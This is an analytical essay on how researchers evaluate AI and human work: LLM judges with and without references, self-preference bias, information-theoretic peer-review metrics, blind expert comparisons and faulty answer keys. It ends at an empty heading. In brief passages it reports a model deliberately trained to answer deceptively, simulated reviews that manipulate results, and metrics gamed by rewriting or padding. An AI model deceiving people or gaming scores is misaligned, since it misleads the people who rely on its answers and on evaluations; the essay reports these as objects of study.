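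Without a reference, the judges agreed with people 73.7% of the time on average. Agreement rose to 79.1% when the prompt presented the reference as an example of a good response and told the judge to check facts against it. When the prompt only asked which response was more similar to the reference, agreement was 77.7%. The prompt that reached 79.1% also told the judge to discourage content that went beyond the reference, which could penalize a response for adding something useful.

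The judges differ widely around the average. The table shows agreement with people for seven of the 11 judges and for GPT-4o, which judged using references it had written itself.

| Judge | Without a reference | With a reference as a guide | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61.2% | 69.6% | +8.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 63.7% | 73.2% | +9.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8% | 79.4% | +7.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.8% | 85.7% | +4.9 |
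| Qwen-2.5-14B | 83.3% | 82.4% | −0.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 83.4% | 84.6% | +1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6% | 85.9% | +0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.8% | 87.6% | +0.8 |

Asking GPT-4o to score answers by their similarity to its own references lowered its agreement with people to 84.6%, although the same instruction had helped the weaker judges. A weak judge is more reliable when it compares an answer with a good one than when it assesses the answer unaided, but a strong judge that only measures similarity misses things it could otherwise detect.

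Shi and colleagues also used judges to train two small models, with references written by DeepSeek-V3. They rewarded the models for responses that the judge preferred, then tested them on AlpacaEval, where another language model compares responses with GPT-4's. One of them, Llama-3-8B, scored 56.4 when the reward was ROUGE similarity to the references, 67.5 when it came from a judge without references, and 73.1 when the judge used the references as a guide. ROUGE and the best judge had the same references, so most of the difference between their scores must come from how each method used them. References helped substantially with coding and mathematics, but one of the two models gained less from them on creative tasks.

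In a study of longer writing, removing the reference reduced the judge's agreement with people far more, even though the judge was strong. For *RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with backgrounds in writing rated, from 1 to 5, texts that nine models had written for 200 instructions in four tasks. GPT-5.2 then scored pairs of these texts, and the researchers checked whether it favoured the one that people had rated higher. Professional writers wrote most of the references, but in 10.5% of cases the researchers replaced the human text with a model's because the model's did better in blind comparisons.

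The table shows agreement with people when the judge had the full prompt, and when the researchers removed one part of it.

| Prompt | Filling a gap in a text | Expanding an outline | Revising a draft | Writing from a short instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Without the list of desired traits | 78% | 82% | 78% | 76% |
| Without the rubric | 76% | 78% | 74% | 72% |
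| Without the reference | 72% | 64% | 64% | 56% |

For writing from a short instruction, agreement fell by 36 points to 56%, little better than random guessing. Every figure is a multiple of 2%, which suggests that the researchers tested one pair for each of the 50 instructions in a task. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the 56% runs from about 42% to 70%. The drop is too large to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

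Although GPT-5.2 probably did not need the reference to understand the task, since it can write such texts itself, the reference may have supplied details missing from the instruction. The researchers had built each instruction from the finished text that became its reference, and for this task the instruction contained little more than a topic and the conventions of the genre. Removing the reference did the least damage in gap-filling, where the surrounding text also indicates what would fit. A reference may also give the judge a fixed point of comparison, since without one it could give two competent texts nearly the same score. The researchers had also designed the prompt to include a reference, so a prompt written for judging without one might have done better.

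### When the effect changes with the prompt

The results are less consistent in a related study of Chinese writing. *HoWToBench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of prompting two judges on 300 items. The basic method asks for a score directly, and the rubric method adds detailed criteria. In the third method, Tree-of-Writing, the judge scores aspects such as language and logic separately, and a program combines these scores using weights that a model set for each instruction. The table gives the correlation between the judges' and people's average scores for the models that wrote the texts.

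| Judge and method | With a reference | Without a reference |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, basic | 0.688 | 0.592 |
| DeepSeek, rubric | 0.585 | 0.452 |
| DeepSeek, Tree-of-Writing | 0.748 | 0.714 |
| Gemini, basic | 0.160 | 0.697 |
| Gemini, rubric | 0.716 | 0.423 |
| Gemini, Tree-of-Writing | 0.723 | 0.749 |

The basic and rubric methods did worse without a reference in three of the four cases, but Gemini with the basic method did much better without one, although Feng and colleagues write that both methods do worse. References made little difference to Tree-of-Writing, perhaps because scoring each aspect separately gives the judge some of the structure that a reference would provide.

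The reported rank correlations appear to be based on only nine models. With nine models, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.93. The two columns use the same texts and human ratings, so the differences between them are less noisy than this interval suggests, but the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

They also replaced the human references with texts by three language models, and concluded that judges generally agreed better with people when given human references. But the machine-written references gave the higher correlation in 9 of 18 comparisons. For the DeepSeek judge, texts by o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked better than the human ones with every method, while texts by DeepSeek-V3 always worked worse. The last result would make sense if a reference gives a judge little new information when it resembles the judge's own output.

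### When the references are poor

*Beyond Text Matching* (Shang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge that has no reference with older metrics that need one, using tasks from reverse engineering. Reverse engineers try to understand a program without its original source code. A decompiler turns the program into rough code, but the function names and the developers' comments are gone. Language models can then suggest names, summarize what a function does, or rewrite the code to make it more readable.

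Older metrics compare these outputs with the original names, comments and code, which can be poor references. Few functions have usable comments, and compilation may change the program so much that the source no longer corresponds closely to it.

Three reverse-engineering experts, all among the study's authors, scored 1,233 outputs from 1 to 5. Nine language models judged the same outputs from the decompiled code alone. The models' scores correlated with the experts' at 0.63 on average, compared with 0.35 for the older metrics. The best judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged 0.71, and the best older metric, which compares sentence embeddings, averaged 0.47.

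The judges' figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the best of nine combinations of prompt and temperature (a setting for randomness) for each model. But this selection explains little of the gap between the judges and the older metrics. The judges' average Kendall's τ was 0.54 across all the settings and 0.58 with the best ones, while the older metrics averaged 0.29.

The references may still have been useful. The experts could see the original source code while scoring, but the study did not test how the judges would have scored with it. The judges' mistakes suggest that it might have helped. In 149 cases, their average score differed from the experts' by at least two points. The researchers examined 100 of these and attributed 34 to code with too few clues about its purpose, and 14 to missing context, such as which other functions call the one in question. Another 12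 were outputs that read well but had no support in the code.

### When the judge could not do the task itself

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had people label 1,200 responses by language models as correct or incorrect, and asked other models to do the same. The model judges struggled with questions they could not answer themselves, even when their overall agreement with people looked high. The quality of the references mattered more than the strength of the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with people better when it had high-quality references than GPT-4o did with machine-written ones.

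A simple calculation shows why weak judges should gain the most. Suppose that a judge can answer a share s of the questions itself. It grades responses to those questions with accuracy a, and responses to the others with a lower accuracy b. If a correct reference raises its accuracy on the others to a, the overall gain is

gain = (1 − s) × (a − b)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, a judge that can answer 90% of the questions gains 3 percentage points from a reference, and one that can answer 40% gains 18. The results of Shi and colleagues follow this pattern, with gains of over eight points for the weakest judges and about one point or less for the strongest. The o3-based metric TASER also fits the pattern, since it gained little from references when ranking systems at WMT25.

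It also matters who wrote the reference. When the 11 judges first wrote their own answers and used them as references, they agreed with people 73.3% of the time, only one point more than with a similar prompt that had no reference. A judge's own answer adds little information that the judge didn't already have. GPT-4o gained almost nothing from its own references, presumably for the same reason, while human-edited references improved every leading model Shi and colleagues tried on a set of deliberately misleading examples.

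But when the researchers replaced the judges' own answers with GPT-4o's and left the prompt unchanged, agreement rose only to 74.0%. The larger gains came with the prompt that explained how to use the reference, so the assumption that a correct reference raises accuracy all the way to a is too generous. The calculation also assumes that a correct answer exists, so it is of little use for understanding *RAVEL*, where a capable judge seems to have learned from the reference what kind of writing people expected.

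### Self-preference and real differences in quality

A judge's inability to answer a question can also look like favouritism. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than they deserve. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) explains that how often a model prefers its own text is a poor measure of this bias, because a strong model's answers may be better. One solution is to use tasks with checkable answers and look only at cases where the judge's own answer was worse.

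Even then, the judge may choose its own wrong answer because the question is hard. If it believed the answer when writing it, it will probably still believe it when judging. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) deals with this by adding a stand-in, a model of similar ability that also got the question wrong. The test compares how often the judge favours each wrong answer:

T = average of (preference for its own wrong answer − preference for the stand-in's wrong answer)

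If a judge picks its own wrong answer over a right one in 40% of cases, and a stand-in model's wrong answer over a right one in 36%, only the difference of four percentage points is evidence of self-preference. The rest reflects the judge's difficulty with the questions.

Statistical controls can have a similar effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models scored selections that they and other models had made. The judges at first appeared to favour their own, but the model with the largest apparent bias, Kimi K2.6, had made selections that nearly every other judge scored highly too. Two of the ten judges also gave inflated scores and barely distinguished good work from bad. After the researchers controlled for quality and excluded these two, the only remaining effect was that judges scored their own selections lower for originality. A separate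 analysis of all ten judges found no significant self-preference on average, but the effect varied considerably between judges, so some may still have favoured their own selections. As the title says, telling a judge whether work is its own or another's biases its scores, which is a reason to hide the source.

The check by Shang and colleagues is weaker. They found that three judges' scores correlated with the experts' scores about equally well for the judges' own outputs and for other models' outputs, and concluded that the judges did not prefer their own. But adding the same amount to every score does not change a correlation. If the experts give three of a model's outputs 1, 2 and 3, and the model gives them 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though the model has overrated each output by a point.

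A judge also doesn't need to recognize its own work to favour it. *Who Judges Matters* cites studies that link self-preference to how predictable a text is to the judge, and others in which judges favoured models from the same family or models that behave similarly. If judges favour predictable text, and other models' writing is more predictable to them than people's, they could favour machine writing in general over human writing. Prism-src has a preference for predictable text built in, because its score is based on probability.

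### Do judges undervalue human writing?

To reveal a bias against people, a test again needs human texts, along with the judge's own and other models', and expert ratings of all three. For each kind, let D be the average of the judge's score minus the experts' score. Then

self-preference = D(own texts) − D(other models' texts)

bias against people = D(other models' texts) − D(human texts)

Suppose a judge overrates its own texts by 0.5 points and other models' texts by 0.4, but scores human texts as the experts do. A test without human texts would show a self-preference of only 0.1 points, so the judge might seem fair, even though it puts human texts at a 0.4-point disadvantage against other models' texts.

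Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on tasks from its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round of tests, none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

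If the human work was better, quality cannot explain that preference. But Epoch decided what counted as better, so part of the disagreement could be about taste. The models may also have favoured machine work in general rather than their own work specifically. Asking each model to compare a different model's output with the human work would help show which.

In the summarization study by Liu and colleagues, by contrast, the five models mostly chose the human summary, as the annotators did. This could be because each model judged only summaries by others, which ruled out self-preference, or because the judges had the source and could check summaries for omissions and errors. A research plan or a chart has no source text that determines what it should contain. A model that unknowingly leaves something important out of its plan may also miss the omission when it judges the plan. That would be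 the problem Krumdick and colleagues described, and it would lead the model to prefer its own work even without a bias toward its own output.

The two results are therefore compatible. A judge may recognize better human work when it can check the content, but not when it lacks the expertise that made the work better. The studies differ in too many ways to show which factor matters most.

*HoWToBench* allows an indirect comparison between experts' preferences and an LLM judge's scores. While preparing the references, experts compared each human text with texts by GPT-4o, GLM-4-plus and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and chose the human text as the best of the four for 89.5% of the 1,302 instructions. The Tree-of-Writing judge later scored the models on a scale where 5 to 7 mostly means "comparable to the reference" and 8 to 10 means better. GPT-4o averaged 5.81, and the other two averaged 5.34 and 5.43.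 These averages rate all three models as about as good as the references, even though the experts had preferred the references for most instructions.

This could mean the judge missed much of what the experts valued. It could also mean the human texts were only slightly better each time, which would produce a clear preference but a small difference in scores. The averages also include marks for formatting, some of which come from fixed rules rather than comparison with the reference.

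A panel of judge models from different companies can reduce the effect of each model's preference for its own work, but not the effect of a preference they all share. In *HoWToBench*, the scores of different judges correlated well with one another, but the scores of two judges correlated very poorly with human judgments.

Giving a judge more to inspect may help. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a judge that opens the human's and the AI's files in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center concluded that human judges are still necessary. A judge has to look beyond the finished picture, as one of the paper's examples shows. Asked to design a bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive image made with an image generator, but the 3D model the image was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface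 textures.

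## Peer reviews: using another person's text as evidence instead of as the standard

Two experts can both write good reviews of the same scientific paper even if they notice different flaws and disagree about whether to publish it. According to the survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), researchers at first scored machine-written reviews by their similarity to a "ground-truth" human review. This method treats one reviewer's opinion as the correct one.

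LLM judges can score a review without a correct one to compare it to, but its wording affects their scores. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) compared 674 human reviews from two machine-learning conferences with 4,044 rewrites by language models. The rewrites kept the reviewers' judgments and arguments, and in 94% of their verdicts on a sample, annotators found that both versions gave authors equivalent feedback. Yet 23 of 29 metrics for judging a review's content gave the two versions significantly different scores. One metric's score for comprehensiveness rose by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 5.

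*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) proposes the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information (GEM), which measures how much one review helps a language model predict what another reviewer of the same paper wrote. The metric doesn't require anyone to judge quality.

### How GEM works

The idea comes from *peer prediction*, a method economists introduced in 2005 to reward honest opinions that nobody can verify. It pays a person according to how well their report predicts someone else's. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* that the original method required knowing in advance how people's reports are related, such as how often a second person answers "good" when the first does. Researchers could estimate this for ratings but not for free text. Lu and colleagues got these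 probabilities from a language model, and GEM builds on their work.

To score a candidate review y using another person's review r, GEM takes four steps:

1. GPT-4o rewrites both reviews as short lines such as "The reviewer criticizes" followed by the point, leaving out style and details of the paper.
2. A second language model, Llama 3.1, reads y and calculates the probability of r, token by token.
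3. It calculates the probability of r again without seeing y.
4. The program subtracts the logarithms:

GEM(y, r) = log P(r | y) − log P(r)

The average over many papers estimates the *mutual information* between the candidate's reviews and other people's, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

Suppose r criticizes a paper for not comparing its method with an older one. Without the candidate review, the model gives this criticism a probability of 0.02. The candidate makes a related point, which raises the probability to 0.08, so it scores log₂(0.08 ÷ 0.02) = 2 bits. If it had lowered the probability to 0.01, it would have scored −1 bit.

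Someone could earn points by merely restating the abstract, since knowing the paper's topic makes some criticisms likelier. A variant called GEM-S therefore gives the model the abstract a in both calculations:

GEM-S(y, r) = log P(r | y, a) − log P(r | a)

In the example, suppose the abstract alone raises the probability of the criticism from 0.02 to 0.04, and the candidate's point raises it to 0.08 with or without the abstract.

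| Candidate review | Probability of the criticism | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the abstract | 0.04 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Makes the related point | 0.08 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Makes the same point in polished prose | 0.08 | 2 bits | 1 bit |

Polish earns nothing here because of a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If someone rewrites a review with a procedure σ that adds no information about the paper, then

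I(σ(Y); R) ≤ I(Y; R)

where I is mutual information, and Y and R stand for the two reviewers' texts across all papers. The theorem concerns true mutual information, though, and GEM only estimates it. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* shows that if the estimate is always within ε of the truth, rewriting can raise the average score by at most 2ε. Like the similar bound for reference-free metrics, this one holds only if the estimate is accurate even for unusual texts.

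### People and models on the same footing

GEM needs another review of the same paper to score a review, so it is not strictly reference-free. But it uses that other review as evidence about the paper, not as the right answer. The other review doesn't have to be better than the one being scored, or even particularly good. An evaluator can score a person's review and a model's against the same third review, and either can score higher.

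This is held-out scoring with a different measure of closeness, and it still partly rewards writing what most people write. A candidate review that raises the points most reviewers would raise about a paper predicts r better than one with an unusual insight. But generic complaints that fit any paper add little to the score, because the model's P(r) already reflects how common they are.

Xu and colleagues had 20 models review 300 papers submitted to the 2023 ICLR machine-learning conference. Several large models scored above the human average on both GEM and GEM-S. But when the researchers also conditioned on the strengths and weaknesses stated by the papers' authors, human reviewers scored higher than every model. The researchers suggest that models repeat the authors' points, while human reviewers save effort by leaving them out.

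The instructions may also have helped the models by requiring at least four strengths and four weaknesses with detailed arguments. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) corrects for this kind of thoroughness in a simpler measure, the share of human reviewers' weaknesses that a review also finds. It scores each human reviewer against the paper's other reviewers. If a typical reviewer of that paper lists K weaknesses, a review that lists more receives its average score over all possible selections of K of them.

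No expert rated the reviews in the GEM comparison, so it is unclear which ranking best reflects their quality. Lu and colleagues' earlier version scored human reviews of ICLR papers above GPT-4's, and GPT-4's above GPT-3.5's.

### Tests against an LLM judge

Xu and colleagues compared GEM with human ratings using about 180 reviews that students had written of one another's project proposals in a machine-learning course. The instructor had graded each review A, B or C. The rank correlation with these grades was 0.43 for GEM, 0.48 for GEM-S and 0.54 for GPT-4o as a judge, compared with −0.24 for ROUGE-L. With so few reviews, the difference between GEM-S and GPT-4o could be due to chance. Students wrote all the reviews, so the test can't show whether GEM treats human-written and model-written text equally.

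The researchers then altered human reviews of the ICLR papers and measured the change in the average score, in standard deviations.

| Change to the review | GEM | GEM-S | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every other sentence deleted | −0.40 | −0.41 | −1.29 |
| The same, with GPT-4o filling the gaps | −0.31 | −0.21 | −0.42 |
| Replaced by a model's review of the abstract alone | −0.19 | −0.57 | +0.72 |
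| Rephrased by GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.05 | +0.19 |
| Rephrased by Llama 3.1 | −0.11 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Meaningless sentences added | −0.06 | −0.07 | +0.11 |

The first three changes remove information and should lower the score, while the last three should not raise it. GEM and GEM-S passed all six tests. The judge was more sensitive to deleted sentences, but it rated reviews by a model given only the abstract higher than reviews by people with access to the whole paper.

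GEM did less well when several of the same researchers tested it again in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*. They ran 30 tests on seven datasets, and a metric failed a test if rewriting or padding a text significantly raised the scores it gave. GEM failed seven tests, while four LLM judges each failed 18 to 26. But GEM failed five of the six tests on ICLR reviews, the kind of text it was designed for, and the judges failed three to six of them.

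GEM's scores rose whether the rewrite made a review more positive, more negative, more hedged or more extreme. Since opposite changes had the same effect, the cause was probably the rewriting itself. The new prompt for rephrasing also let the model reorganize the review, which may have made it easier to match with the other review. Rephrasing had a small effect on GEM's scores, 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.17 for GPT-5-mini as a judge and 0.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

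### Comparing claims instead of probabilities

The retest also introduced a metric that doesn't need token probabilities, which many commercial models don't reveal. A language model splits the other review into separate claims and decides whether the candidate supports each one. It does the same with reviews of unrelated papers. The score is

share of claims supported in r − share of claims supported in the unrelated reviews

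A candidate that supports five of the ten claims in r and two of ten in the unrelated reviews gets 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Vague remarks raise both shares, so the subtraction cancels their effect.

This metric passed all 30 tests of rewriting and padding. It missed three of the 37 cases in which the researchers had removed or corrupted information, while GEM missed five. But it agreed less well with human grades than GEM did on one of two sets of student reviews, with a correlation of 0.20 compared with 0.46, and about equally well on the other.

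Passing a manipulation test only means the score did not rise significantly, so an insensitive metric can pass too. TVD-MI, which Robertson and Koyejo (2025) introduced in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, also passed all 30 but missed 15 of the 37 degradations. It is computed by having a language model judge whether two whole texts have the same source. If the model recognizes 90% of the pairs about the same paper and rejects 80% of the unrelated pairs, the score is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7.

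Robertson and Koyejo found that TVD-MI separated honest ICLR reviews from manipulative or lazy ones on average. For individual papers, though, it ranked a pair of honest reviews above a mixed pair only 54% of the time, where chance is 50%.

### When the other reviews come from models

Robertson and Koyejo's results also show how the choice of comparison texts can put people at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the simulated reviews, following different instructions. Its honest reviews averaged a TVD-MI score of 0.90, and reviews in which it manipulated the paper's results averaged 0.89. Real human reviews averaged 0.82, probably because GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the texts they were compared with.

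Xu and colleagues had warned that GEM might unfairly give GPT-4o the highest score if every reviewer submitted text written by GPT-4o. Reviewers increasingly use language models, so supposedly human reviews may no longer be neutral evidence.

*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) addresses the same problem in labelling tasks. It conditions on a language model's answers, much as GEM-S conditions on the abstract, so that people get credit only for information the model would not have supplied. But conditioning on one answer doesn't remove everything a model's answers share. In a preference-labelling task, two GPT-4 answers still had a mutual information of 0.26 after conditioning on a third, compared with about 0.05 for random answers.

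### Lone insights and shared mistakes

Suppose a candidate review correctly points out an error that the other reviewer missed in a proof. Both reviews also say that an experiment is missing when it is in the appendix. The first point adds nothing to the candidate's score because it doesn't make the other review, r, any more likely, while the second might add 2 bits. Adding more reviewers helps if one of them also spotted the error in the proof, but it doesn't help with a mistake that many reviewers make.

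Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that their method measures information shared with peers, not correctness. They also warn that a reviewer could raise the score by adding as many details of the paper as possible, useful or not. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because those details are new information about the paper.

GEM may also give no credit for evidence, because its first step removes details. A criticism backed by careful evidence and a vague version of the same criticism may end up as the same short line.

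The scores also depend on the models used to produce them. The size of the model that estimates the probabilities mattered little, since rankings from the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 had a correlation of 0.93. The choice of model to rewrite the reviews mattered more. When Xu and colleagues used Llama 3.2 instead of GPT-4o, GEM's correlation with the instructor's grades fell from 0.43 to 0.27, and padding a review now raised its score. Among the 18 models ranked both ways, Llama 3 70B rose from 11th to third, but Llama 3.1 70B fell from sixth to 11th, so the switch doesn't seem to simply favour Llama models.

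A weak estimator can work well when the other participants are honest. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it using the same gain in log-probability. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the estimator had only 135 million parameters. The estimator only had to measure whether one answer made another more likely, which it could do without being able to identify the right answer.

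But three of the four participants in that experiment were not told to deceive, and the questions had definite answers. The theoretical guarantee covers one participant who deceives alone, not several who coordinate. Reviewers who share a misconception can have a similar effect without coordinating, because each one's error helps predict the others' errors.

Catching such errors requires checking the reviews against the paper. *ReviewScore* (2025) calls a review point misinformed if it is a question the paper already answers or a criticism based on a false claim about the paper. The complaint about the missing experiment would fail this check however many reviewers made it.

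## Expert work: blind comparison, shared rubrics and faulty answer keys

A careful reader can check a peer review against the paper, but checking a building plan, a legal memo or a physics calculation usually takes another expert. To compare a professional's work with a model's fairly, researchers mainly either have experts judge the two without knowing who produced which, or score both with the same list of criteria. When a task has a single right answer, they usually still rely on an answer key that people wrote, which can be wrong.

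### Blind comparison in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents an OpenAI benchmark covering 44 occupations, including law, nursing and industrial engineering. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, usually with files attached, and the deliverable the expert produced, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck.

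For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the expert's deliverable with models' versions. They read the request and the attached files, ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables and explained their choice. Seven models attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. Because the expert's version is ranked too, it can lose to a model's version, and a model gets no credit for resembling it.

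Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% and GPT-4o had a win rate of 12.5%.

Counting ties as successes makes a model look closer to parity than it is. If a model and an expert are equally good and graders declare a tie in a share t of comparisons, the model's share of wins and ties is

(1 − t)/2 + t = (1 + t)/2

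With ties in 20% of comparisons, two equal contestants would each reach 60%, not 50%.

Individual verdicts were also uncertain. Patwardhan and colleagues showed other experts the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, and in 23% of the ratings these experts preferred GPT-5's version. In about 29% they called it bad or catastrophic, and their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar".

The requests also gave models more help than a real client might. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. The main comparison therefore gives experts no credit for working out what a vague client wants.

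GDPval's original results cover models from 2024 and 2025. The Remote Labor Index, a similar test used by the Center for AI Safety, has results for 2026 models. It measures how often AI agents can complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and audio. People compare each result with a paid professional's, which the Center calls the gold standard, although they can judge the AI's version to be better. When the index first appeared, the best agent did at least as well as the professional on 2.5% of projects. That share later reached 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Although these models are newer, their scores are far below GDPval's, probably because the projects are harder, so the two benchmarks don't form a single trend.

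### Clues to authorship

Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but did not change the style or content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs also contained stray black squares, which an experienced grader could have learned to recognize.

Patwardhan and colleagues did not measure how often graders guessed the author or whether guessing affected their choices. Graders who recognized AI work could favor it or penalize it, depending on what they think of AI. Asking graders to guess the author after each verdict would show how blind the comparison was.

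Some of the clues were also faults. When the researchers prompted GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them, the black squares disappeared and the model's win rate rose by five percentage points. Part of the experts' lead over GPT-5 therefore came from presentation.

### How well did the automatic grader agree with people?

OpenAI also trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. A verdict counts as 1 if it favours the model, 0 if it favours the expert and 0.5 for a tie, and the agreement between a human verdict H and an automatic verdict A is

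1 − |H − A|

On average, the automatic grader agreed with people 65.7% of the time, and people agreed with one another 70.8% of the time.

The small gap is less impressive than it looks because most models lost most comparisons, so a program could often agree with people by always choosing the expert's version. The four OpenAI models had an average win rate of 29%. Ignoring ties, such a program would have agreed with people on about 71% of these models' comparisons, but it could not have told one model from another. The comparison with 65.7% is rough because that average also covers models from other companies.

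Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from an expert's. It was lower for OpenAI's more capable models, and Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models favour their own output. They excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the program could not grade them reliably, for example when a task required internet access, and they still recommend human graders.

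### Rubrics that experts write

HealthBench scores answers against written criteria instead of comparing them with a rival answer. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. The best models' average score doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower, and they remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

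With a rubric, graders can score a physician's answer and a model's in the same way, without requiring either to match anyone's wording. But the rubric may still reflect its author's preferences in its criteria and their point values. In an invented example, a woman writes that her elderly mother has been dizzy since starting a new tablet. Two physicians both ask which tablet it is (4 points) and explain when to seek urgent care (4 points). With the remaining space, physician A explains how a tablet can cause dizziness, and physician B explains how to avoid a fall. In a rubric, each would give 2 points for the advice they chose themselves.

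| Answer | Score on A's rubric | Score on B's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Physician A | 10 | 8 |
| Physician B | 8 | 10 |
| Model that covers everything at length | 10 | 10 |

As in the rain example, each author scores best by their own standard, but the loss is much smaller because the rubric rewards content the two physicians share. The table also shows how a rubric can favour thorough writers. A long answer is more likely to meet any given criterion, so a brief answer loses points unless the rubric also penalizes unnecessary text.

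HealthBench involved 262 physicians, so no single doctor's habits can dominate its average, but preferences that most of them share would still affect it. The caption rubric THumB was more exposed to individual preferences because the people who designed it also did the scoring. Researchers could measure this kind of bias by having two experts independently write rubrics for the same task, then scoring the same answers with both rubrics.

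Epoch AI's rubrics describe what it expects of its employees. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. In November, Hong reported on six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Even the two that ranked highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities fell short of the employee standard.

A score of 65% does not mean that a model can do 65% of the job, because some criteria are much easier to meet than others. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected every one of these results or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. In one case, a model that had many examples of Epoch's style produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

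A score of 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task to a model, so the scale can't show that a model works better than an employee. It also doesn't show how often employees would reach 100% if someone graded their work blind. The average score also depends on the choice of tasks. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If benchmark designers keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the average will understate how much of the work models can do.

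### Physics problems with wrong solutions

An answer key seems safer when the answer is a number. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems and their solutions from theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. Many of the answers were formulas with many equivalent forms, so the researchers specified values for the quantities involved and graded the resulting numbers, without needing an LLM judge.

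GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, solved 49 of the 50. It seemed at first to have failed on several more, but when the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Once the experts corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every case.

Such cases become a larger share of a model's apparent mistakes as the model improves. Suppose that a share e of the key's answers and a share m of the model's are wrong, that their errors are independent, and that two wrong answers never coincide. When the model and the key disagree, the probability that the model is right is

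e(1 − m) ÷ (e + m − em)

If 4% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that fails on half the problems is right in only 4% of its disagreements with the key, while a model that fails on 2% is right in 66% of its disagreements. The same key can therefore be good enough for testing weak models but misleading for strong ones, unless someone solves the disputed problems again.

Checking only the answers where the key and the model disagree can miss errors they share. Independent mistakes would rarely produce the same long decimal, but a flawed formula in the literature could produce the same wrong answer in both. Some of the experts had also used AI tools to work out their solutions.

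The researchers also adjusted the key for two problems that left a convention unspecified, accepting the different choices that the models had made. Astra failed only one problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. No model solved it, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that its solution involves some play on the terms in the question.

The researchers suggest that some models may already have surpassed the best human researchers at concrete calculations. The corrections give this some support, since the experts' first solutions contained several errors and Astra's final answers contained only one. But the experts were not competing, and nobody gave the same problems to a second group of physicists. The researchers also ran each model only once per test condition.

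Faulty problems can be much more common than this. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch AI corrected that share of the problems in its mathematics benchmark. Scores rose, but the models stayed in broadly the same order. That is plausible because a wrong answer in the key takes a point from every model that solves the problem correctly. Wrong answers do more damage when models are compared with the experts who wrote the key, because scoring against it treats those experts as perfect.

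### The same labels scored against two keys

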